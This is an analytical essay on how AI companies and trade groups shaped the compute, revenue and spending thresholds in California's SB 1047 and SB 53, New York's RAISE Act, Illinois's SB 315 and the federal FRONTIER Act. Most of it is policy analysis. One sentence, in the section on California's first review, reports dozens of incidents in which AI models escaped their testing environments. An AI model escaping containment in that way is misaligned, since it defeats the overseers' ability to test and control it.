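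Still, the opposition of four large companies is weaker evidence against the moat claim than it first appears. The $100 million condition already excluded nearly all start-ups, so the duties would have cost the incumbents money without protecting them from many competitors. Even an incumbent that cared only about its market share had good reason to oppose the bill. A request to lower or remove the condition would have been much better evidence that a company wanted a moat, because it could have brought smaller rivals under the duties. There is no sign that any of the five companies made such a request. The closest was Anthropic's fine-tuning threshold, which would have covered more companies at first.

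SB 1047 could have given Anthropic an advantage over some of its larger competitors. Anthropic pointed out in August that some companies had still not adopted a safety framework, while it had published its own the year before. The bill would have required a framework, so complying would have cost those companies more than Anthropic. However, the bill would have applied only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a model.

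The evidence fits the near-threshold claim somewhat better. The best models had been trained with about a tenth of the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so every leading developer could expect the law to cover its next generation of models or the one after. Anthropic wanted an agency that could raise the threshold, as the claim predicts. The other companies had less reason to argue over the number while they still hoped to stop the bill. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have delayed their duties by only about a year and a half at the growth rates of the time, while a veto would remove them.

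### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and his main stated objection was to the basis of its thresholds. Newsom (2024) wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

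His second objection is close to the Chamber of Commerce's argument for regulating uses. His first instead supports a broader law, since covering small but dangerous models would have to mean covering more developers. None of the companies had asked for that. Meta later made the same point about small models to the European Commission, but used it to argue for abolishing the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

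Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also did not mention liability for other people's misuse, which CCIA had stressed in its veto request. His message gives little support to the idea that any one company's letter persuaded him, though his public reasons, like a company's, may be incomplete. A year later he signed SB 53, which again used 10^26 FLOP, so he could accept a threshold based on size when it came with lighter duties.

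## Who shaped the thresholds in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier AI. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener used its advice to expand SB 53, which until then had covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published on 9 July, announced that the new version would impose transparency requirements on the largest AI companies. Lawmakers then changed the bill's scope three times in two months. New York and Illinois later adopted California's definitions, so these changes determined which companies have the heaviest duties in all three states.

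### Three changes in two months

The 8 July text defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the company's size. A large developer's duties also covered its weaker models. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol only by explaining why the model posed no material risk of catastrophe.

On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a revenue test of $100 million. Its staff explained that the working group had concluded that training compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply, and that they wanted to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups". They noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency framework published on 7 July. Wiener accepted the amendment and told the committee that the bill's goal was "not to sweep up startups", according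 to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The figure rose from $100 million to $500 million in the 2 September text. On 20 August the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) was still working from the 17 July text. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the September text repeats the earlier sentence about start-ups with the new figure, but does not explain the increase.

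The last change, on 5 September, created the two tiers that are now law. The table shows how each version treated three hypothetical developers, all of which have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Version of SB 53 | $50 million in revenue | $300 million in revenue | $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July: compute threshold only | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
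| 17 July: $100 million revenue test | None | Full duties | Full duties |
| 2 September: $500 million revenue test | None | None | Full duties |
| 5 September: two tiers | Light duties | Light duties | Full duties |

The smallest developer was therefore worse off under the final text than under the previous two versions, because it now had to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. The middle developer gained the most, since it would have had full duties under the July version.

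It is not clear who asked for $500 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but the opponents did not request it in the letters that the committee printed. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the bill to stop using developer size at all. Chamber of Progress criticised a $100 million threshold for the cost of compute, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53.

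Some of the bargaining took place in private. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee on 11 September that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said they were meant "to address good faith concerns about large developers" and to add transparency duties for small ones, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing.

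If the near-threshold claim is right, the request should have come from a company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, or from one that expected to be in that range when the law took effect. The largest developers had nothing to gain from the higher revenue test. Wiener named Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that would have heavier obligations than start-ups, and the test exempted none of them.

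### What the trade groups asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, wrote jointly to lawmakers to oppose SB 53 unless it was amended, and they still held that position at the September hearing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and quoted Newsom's veto message.

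The working group's report supported them on this point. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because these could miss small but influential developers and cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, since revenue matters only if the company has also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic, but the report's advice went against the kind of test Anthropic had proposed.

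DeepSeek is a poor example of what the revenue test leaves out, because SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek R1 even without that test. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 3% of California's threshold. Lawmakers would have needed a much lower compute threshold or a capability test to cover it. The trade groups suggested that lawmakers could write the bill to anticipate national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, but a law that relied on future benchmarks might have covered nobody at first.

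Still, if the moat claim is right, incumbents should object to a start-up exemption, and these groups did. CCIA's members include Google and Meta. The groups repeated the objection in September, after lawmakers had expanded the exemption. These objections are better evidence for the moat claim than anything the companies said about SB 1047's thresholds.

There are three reasons not to give it much weight. First, the groups wanted lighter duties for everyone, whereas an incumbent trying to burden its smaller rivals would want expensive ones. The Chamber's representative told the committee in July that its members were "heavily concerned" about mandatory audits. Second, in the July letter, the groups asked for a focus on risk "so as to not capture all big foundational models", which suggests that they cared more about exempting large companies' models than about covering small companies' models.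 Third, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover small, dangerous models, so any opponent of SB 53 had a reason to repeat that argument to him.

The letter also shows that companies in the industry disagreed with each other. One heading was a warning to lawmakers about "competing viewpoints in industry" and the danger of giving some companies a competitive advantage. One issue listed under it was who should be responsible when one company modifies another's model. That question divides companies that build models from companies that adapt them, which is not the same as the division between incumbents and entrants.

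### What the trade groups got

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The changes between July and September fit that description.

| Trade groups' request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Base coverage on model risk, not developer size | Revenue test kept, and raised to $500 million |
| Do not regulate low-risk models just because a large developer made them | Only models above 10^26 FLOP are covered |
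| No unchecked power for the Attorney General to redefine who is covered | Power removed; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |
| No mandatory audits | Removed |
| Accept existing model cards in place of a new transparency report | Accepted |
| Penalise false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Do not extend whistleblower protections to contractors | Contractors removed |
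| State that the original developer is not responsible for others' modifications | Not added |
| Allow 60 days to correct a violation | Not added |

The second change probably mattered most to incumbents. TechNet's representative had complained that once a company passed the compute threshold, the bill would apply to every model it developed. A company that sells one very large model and several cheaper ones would have had to publish reports on the cheaper ones or justify leaving them out. Under the final text, it has no such duties for models below 10^26 FLOP. This change helped the largest companies without adding any burden for their rivals, so it fits the view that they wanted lighter regulation much better than it fits the moat claim.

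The third change is harder to interpret. The July bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer starting in 2027, but the new definition could cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could propose a remedy but needed new legislation to include them. The power was therefore much more useful for narrowing the law than for extending it to start-ups.

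The trade groups opposed this power, saying the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered, although an incumbent near the threshold might have been expected to welcome it. They also criticised the restriction on including smaller developers. Together, these complaints look more like distrust of the regulator than a plan to move the threshold in one direction.

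The groups thanked Wiener for his amendments but did not drop their opposition. The committee noted that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. That doesn't explain the Chamber's position, since its September letter discussed the new text in detail and its representative restated its opposition at the hearing.

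### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The bill was already likely to pass the Legislature when Anthropic endorsed it, but Newsom had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier. The endorsement is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic privately wanted no law.

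Anthropic's position on SB 53 is also evidence against the moat claim. Anthropic had put a revenue threshold in its own framework before the committee added one to the bill. When lawmakers raised the figure to five times what Anthropic had suggested, Anthropic did not object, and it praised the bill for exempting "startups and smaller companies", which it thought should be spared unnecessary burdens.

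As with SB 1047, Anthropic had something to gain from SB 53, since it already did most of what the law would require. It argued that without the law, developers of powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 would stop its rivals from doing so. But Anthropic named three other large companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, as having similar practices. If the law gave Anthropic an advantage, it was over large companies that disclosed less, not over start-ups.

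Anthropic's view of the compute threshold changed between 2024 and 2025. In its first letter on SB 1047, it wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold and narrow the law. In 2025 it called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power lawmakers had just taken away from the Attorney General. And it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests.

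A critic could see this as a wish to bring cheaper rivals under the law, but Anthropic did not propose a lower threshold and continued to support the revenue exemption. Under that exemption, a start-up with an efficient but powerful model would have had light duties at most, even if California had lowered the threshold.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the Code, so this would have spared it a second set of rules. The letter did not ask for changes to the compute threshold or the revenue test.

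The final bill moved a little in that direction. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that companies can follow instead of the state's rules, if the federal standards are at least as strict. The bill has no similar provision for the EU's Code. OpenAI's request fits a company that wants one set of rules everywhere. A start-up that signed the Code could also have used the option OpenAI requested, so the request does not support the moat claim.

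The committee's September list of supporters and opponents did not include OpenAI, Google or Meta. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position, he said he couldn't speak for them. All three companies had opposed SB 1047, so their silence suggests that they minded SB 53 less. Google and Meta could also leave the criticism to their trade group, CCIA, though its letter may have been a compromise among members that neither company fully agreed with.

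### New York adopts California's wording

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test. The two bills had similar aims but defined the models they covered differently. According to Maldonado, the RAISE Act combined a training threshold similar to California's with a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered distilled models. The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

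The change in how the law treats distilled models clearly narrowed its scope. Suppose a developer uses the output of its 3 × 10^26 FLOP model to train a new model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of the threshold. The original Act could have covered the smaller model because it was trained on the larger one's output, but the amended Act does not, even if the two are nearly as capable as each other.

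The result may be different if the developer shrinks the large model itself and then trains it further. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts the original training run and any material modifications the developer makes afterwards. On that reading, the smaller model would still be above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have different duties for two models with similar abilities because of how it made them.

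Less obviously, removing the cost condition may eventually bring large models that the original Act would have exempted under the amended text, if their developer has more than $500 million in revenue. Like the cost condition in SB 1047, the one in the original Act would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

Developers with less revenue benefited most. A start-up that spent $150 million on training and earned $200 million a year would have met the original cost condition but is not a large frontier developer under the amended Act. Established companies gained mainly from the exclusion of distilled models, since they often sell cheaper models alongside their best ones.

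It is unclear which companies or trade groups asked Hochul for these changes. If the largest developers did, their request would count against the moat claim, because they would have been asking to exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties and to loosen the rules for models that competitors distil from the leaders' own. An incumbent worried about cheap imitations should have wanted to keep the rules for distilled models. The near-threshold claim would explain the narrower treatment of those models, but not why a large company gave up a cost condition that became more generous every year. If the developers wanted the same definition in both states, that would explain both changes.

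OpenAI later welcomed that outcome. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until Congress adopts a national standard. He praised New York for showing that other states could use California's approach. His comments don't show that OpenAI asked for the amendments.

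### Illinois and the return of audits

California had dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 by September 2025. The bill's July version would have required yearly audits by independent firms, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow. The Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody understood the technology better than its developers and that the state would be creating "a cottage industry". In 2026 Illinois included yearly audits in SB 315, its version of California's law.

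OpenAI supported the Illinois audits. On 15 July 2026, the month SB 315 became law, Lehane listed "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that states should adopt, along with safety frameworks and incident reports. He wrote that Illinois had complemented the other two states' laws by requiring independent verification. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits, even though Altman had called for audits in 2023. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have objected in 2024 to other parts of the bill. Its support is weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because praising a law that already has the votes to pass carries little political risk.

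According to the moat claim, incumbents favour fixed costs such as yearly audits. But the revenue test in Illinois exempts start-ups from the audits, and OpenAI did not ask to lower the revenue threshold. At most, the audits could give OpenAI a smaller moat against mid-sized rivals.

If states followed Lehane's call for matching laws, no single state could change the 10^26 FLOP or $500 million revenue threshold alone. He warned against "policy creep" and said that conflicting state laws would divert resources, especially at start-ups and small companies. That argument favours leaving the thresholds where they are. A company that wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors would instead want at least one large state to lower the revenue threshold.

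Under the moat claim, a company would ask for both heavier duties and wider coverage of small rivals. OpenAI supported audits but did not ask to cover more developers. Anthropic wanted more detailed disclosure and worried that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, but it supported an exemption for small companies. The trade groups objected to that kind of exemption, but they wanted fewer duties. None of them asked for both heavier duties and wider coverage, which together would have burdened start-ups the most.

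### California's first review

Companies had a new chance to influence the thresholds in 2026, when the Department of Technology began its first annual review of SB 53's definitions. The department reserved the right to publish comments with the submitters' names, but its page for the review contains no comments, so it does not show which companies took part or what they requested. The department's report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027.

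Companies have a good argument for a higher compute threshold because the law requires the department to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models *at the frontier*. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those will be well behind the leaders. But more efficient training is an argument for a lower threshold, as it is in the EU. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of relying only on compute and revenue.

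California had still not decided in November 2026 which companies such policies should cover, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A week after the report, the state published recommendations that could make the existing thresholds much less important. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It does not mention an exemption for small developers.

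If lawmakers followed that wording literally, start-ups would have to pay for testing that SB 53 does not require of them. Incumbents could afford the testing more easily, which would give them the kind of advantage over competitors that critics accuse AI companies of wanting. But the proposal came from a state agency advised by three professors and a former White House official, after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will have to decide whether "all" should mean every developer or only those above a threshold.

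## What have firms asked Washington for since 2024?

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made 10^26 FLOP a permanent reporting threshold. Any American company training a model with more compute than that, or planning to within six months, would have had to report every quarter on its training plans, security and safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too.

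Whatever companies wrote about it, the proposal was a poor test of both claims because a quarterly report costs little compared with an audit or a lawsuit. The leading developers were all near the threshold, since no model had crossed 10^26 yet but they expected their next generation to. Even so, an incumbent could not have used the reporting requirement to keep anyone out of the market, and a company near the threshold would not have saved much by avoiding it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

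The White House then invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and that Washington protect them from state AI laws. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. A voluntary scheme needs no threshold, so it is hard to tell from these requests where either company would have set one. OpenAI's proposal looks like preemption of state laws without binding federal rules to replace them, which is what a company would ask for if it preferred no law.

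Anthropic wanted binding duties for the leading developers. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the plan the White House published in July 2025, Anthropic argued for public reporting on safety tests and regretted that the plan did not do more on this. That October, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

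### Anthropic raises its revenue test

Anthropic's first detailed proposal was the transparency framework of July 2025. It exempted small developers and gave two examples of possible cut-offs, about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

Anthropic (2026) published a much longer framework in June 2026, written mainly for Congress. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

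The revenue threshold rose fivefold in eleven months and now counts only revenue from AI. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $600 million would have met the 2025 revenue test but would meet neither part of the 2026 test. Anthropic's revenue is far above both thresholds, so the increase exempts some of its smaller competitors but not Anthropic. This is the opposite of what the moat claim predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025, because by 2026 California and New York had already adopted $500 million and Anthropic may simply have followed them.

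The spending test has the opposite effect. The state laws count only revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little has light duties however large its models are. Anthropic's framework would give it the full set of duties. Such start-ups are also the entrants most likely to challenge Anthropic at the frontier, which supports the moat claim. I think that support is weak, because a company with a research budget of a billion dollars or more can afford to comply. If the duties cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would add at most 2% to that budget.

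### Why Anthropic asked for 10^25

The compute threshold is the part of the proposal that best fits the moat claim. In July 2024 Anthropic wanted a California agency to be able to raise the 10^26 threshold. In 2025 it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point, and in 2026 it asked Congress for 10^25. Over those two years, its best models went from below 10^26 to, almost certainly, well above it. A cynic would expect this sequence from a company that wants a threshold raised when its models are close to it and lowered once they are safely past it.

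But a company that sincerely wanted the threshold to follow capability would also have proposed lowering it. Anthropic says the scope reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". If algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the rate given in the first section, they were equivalent to about a sixfold increase between July 2024 and June 2026, and a developer could then match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold tied to a fixed level of capability should therefore have fallen most of the way to 10^25 by the time Anthropic proposed that figure. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may keep falling, and that lawmakers may eventually want a capability test.

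A compute threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would add only developers that meet the size test and whose largest model falls between the two figures. These are big or very well-funded companies that trail the leaders in training compute. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget is exempt at either threshold because it fails the size test.

Microsoft may have been one of them, since its 2025 model MAI-1-preview was probably in that range. If it has since trained a model above 10^26, it would have duties under either threshold. DeepSeek R1's base model would fall below even Anthropic's threshold.

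So the lower threshold would burden large rivals, not small entrants, and would add very little work for Anthropic. The framework requires a system card (a document describing a model's tests, abilities and limits) only when a new model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A leading developer's cheaper models would rarely need one. Anthropic had also said it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, which applies to models above 10^25, so it probably already had to do much of this work in Europe.

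I doubt that this would help Anthropic much against those rivals. Twenty million dollars a year is a trivial sum for Microsoft. If Anthropic's proposal protects it from anyone, it is mid-sized developers just above the size test, for which the same sum is a larger share of revenue. But Anthropic has raised the revenue threshold in that test.

Two other parts of the framework look more useful commercially. First, Anthropic wants developers to watch for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another company's outputs without permission, and wants official channels for reporting them to the government and other covered developers. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a smaller company to catch up. Second, one of the enforcement options would let an agency restrict access to models already in use, in extreme cases. As with a duty to switch off every copy of a model, only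 a company that had kept its model on its own servers could comply. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic did not itself sign a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose parameters are available to download, although every other major company did.

Both ideas have a plausible safety reason, since neither a stolen model nor a downloaded one can be recalled. But they give a critic who suspects Anthropic of trying to shut out competitors better evidence than the 10^25 threshold does.

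The duties would also be stricter for Anthropic than those in any state law. It would have to publish a risk report every six months and give the unredacted version to an independent evaluator, which would publish its own view of whether the report was right. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue. Another option would let an agency, or a court at the agency's request, stop a developer from deploying further models until it had corrected a violation.

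### OpenAI's blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI says it wants Congress to start from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The paper contains no compute or revenue figures, but this starting point suggests OpenAI would accept thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, at least at first.

| Setting | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
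|---|---|---|
| Compute number | More than 10^25 FLOP | None given; builds on state laws that use 10^26 |
| Size test | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | None given; yearly audits for "large frontier developers" |
| Capability test | Perhaps later | For regular outside technical assessments |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluator reviews the developer's risk reports | Yearly compliance audit, plus government evaluation of the most capable models before release |
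| Power to stop a release | Several options, including a ban on further releases | Government evaluators would have none |
| Preemption | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Yes, for the same risks, once a federal framework exists |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would conduct the evaluations. OpenAI wants the requirement "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, whereas in 2023 Sam Altman wanted an agency that could refuse licences.

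"Most capable" could mean the top three models or the top thirty, so OpenAI has not committed itself to a particular scope. Its best models would still be among the first covered by any such requirement. A narrow requirement would spare its cheaper models and nearly all of its smaller competitors. If the moat claim is right, OpenAI should be asking for a wide one.

The near-threshold claim better explains why OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs a new evaluation. OpenAI cannot expect to avoid the first evaluation, but it updates its models often, so a lenient rule about versions could spare it many later ones. Microsoft was similarly interested in the EU's rules for derived models, where the number that mattered to the company was not the headline threshold.

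OpenAI says it wants to avoid needless barriers for start-ups and "locking today's industry structure into law". However, one of its recommendations could partly entrench that structure. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government devices unless those systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI would already have an evaluation because the law would require one. A start-up whose model counted as frontier but was not among the most capable would have to find an evaluator itself before it could sell to the government. The size of this disadvantage would depend on how easily independent assessors could provide the evaluation, and OpenAI does want the government to help such assessors get started.

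OpenAI's position on preemption had changed since March 2025. It now wanted binding federal duties first, and preemption with them. A company that wants one set of rules would take this position, but so might one that would prefer no rules and was settling for federal ones after three states had passed their own. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress had taken over. These conditions suggest that uniformity was not Anthropic's main concern.

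### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in the same weeks. It kept the states' 10^26 FLOP threshold and their $500 million revenue test for large developers. It added a $50 million revenue floor, below which a developer would have had no duties even if it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that no state law has such a floor. Large developers would have needed an audit every six months by an independent verification organisation, a type of auditor licensed by the government. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years.

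On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the revenue tests with tests that combine revenue and spending. Both sums include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Duty | Who had it in the June draft | Who has it in the FRONTIER Act |
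|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports and incident reports | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with more than $50 million in revenue the previous year | All developers above 10^26 FLOP |
| Published safety framework | Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Outside audit of compliance | The same, every six months | The same, every year |
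| Licensed organisation judges whether safeguards are adequate | The same, every six months | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months; ongoing |

The new figures are three-year totals. The middle tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the top tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. The totals are recalculated every month under the bill, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier mid-year.

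The next table applies the proposals to six invented developers, assuming that their yearly figures have been steady for three years, that all their revenue comes from AI, and that all their AI development spending counts as research. "Light" means transparency and incident reports only. "Full" means a published safety framework and any further duties the proposal places on large developers.

| Revenue a year | AI spending a year | Largest model (FLOP) | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
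|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $100 million | 2 × 10^26 | Light | None | Light | None |
| $20 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Light | None | Middle tier | Full |
| $400 million | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 | Light | Light | Middle tier | None |
| $600 million | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | Full | Full | Light | Full |
| $2 billion | $800 million | 4 × 10^25 | None | None | None | Full |
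| $20 billion | $10 billion | 10^27 | Full | Full | Top tier | Full |

The changes between June and July hurt the second and third developers most. The well-funded start-up, which had no duties before, would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit, and the mid-sized company's duties also grew. The fourth developer benefited because its three-year spending of $900 million fell just under the new threshold. The sixth would still have the heaviest duties.

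As written, the bill is close to what an incumbent would ask for if the moat claim were true. It removed the exemption for the smallest developers and extended the framework and audit requirements to companies that face lighter requirements under state law. It is unclear whether any company asked for the change. Anthropic's spending test covers the same well-funded start-up, but Anthropic would have exempted the mid-sized company. OpenAI had given no figures.

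How harsh the middle tier would be depends on whether its cost is compared with a company's revenue or its spending. If the duties cost $5 million a year, the figure used earlier for the revenue test, a company that barely qualified would pay $15 million over three years. That is 30% of its $50 million in revenue but 1.5% of its $1 billion in spending. Investors must be covering most of that spending, so the 1.5% figure is probably the better guide to whether the duties would drive the company out.

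### Which real companies are in each tier

Google, Meta and OpenAI almost certainly spend and earn enough to be in the top tier. Anthropic very probably does too, as does xAI, whose affiliates include the social network X. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that the June draft would have required to undergo audits. For these companies, the main change in July was that a yearly audit and an ongoing assessment replaced a combined review every six months.

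Microsoft and Amazon are big enough for the bill's top tier, but they fall into it only if they have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP themselves. Selling access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models does not make a company a frontier developer under the bill.

The middle tier would mostly contain younger, heavily funded companies. Mistral is a plausible candidate if it trains a model above 10^26. A research lab that had raised billions but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier because it would fail the $50 million revenue test. Under Anthropic's framework, the same lab would have full duties once it spent more than $1 billion a year.

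Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described the bill as focusing "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the top tier but fits the lowest tier less well, and the bill's harshest power applies to both. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model, including a start-up's, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

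### A regulator that can only raise the thresholds

The June draft would have had CAISI's director recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Act gives the Under Secretary no power to lower them, so only Congress could do that.

This could conflict with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Suppose that by 2029 developers can build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Under Secretary would need a lower threshold to meet the criteria but could not adopt one. But if models at 10^26 FLOP turned out to be harmless, the Under Secretary could exempt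 them by regulation with 180 days' notice.

The reviews also happen only every two years. If leading developers' training compute kept growing at its earlier pace, it would rise at least sixteenfold between reviews, so each review would bring new pressure for an increase. Raising the compute threshold would exempt developers in all three tiers, while raising the top tier's spending threshold would help whichever of the largest companies was closest to it.

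The near-threshold claim predicts that companies will ask for a power to raise the threshold but not lower it, which an incumbent trying to keep out competitors should dislike. Anthropic had wanted such a power in SB 1047, but by June 2026 it was asking for limits on the agency's discretion and a yearly review, without specifying whether the threshold should go up or down. I have seen nothing connecting any company to the wording in the federal bill, and sponsors worried about overregulation could easily have written it themselves.

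### What the companies said about the bills

OpenAI gave the clearest public support for the FRONTIER Act. On 15 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company "supports parts of" the bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed the independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

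The bill gives OpenAI much of what it requested in its blueprint, including yearly audits for large developers and preemption of state laws on the same risks. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the preemption clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the bill also gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers that go well beyond the advisory role OpenAI had in mind for CAISI, which may be one reason the company supported only parts of the bill.

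OpenAI's support is only weak evidence against the moat claim. The audits would cost OpenAI more than they would cost a start-up in the lowest tier, which would not need one. But companies in the middle tier, which are likely to include some of OpenAI's future competitors, would need audits too. OpenAI did not ask for those companies to be included, but it is not known to have objected.

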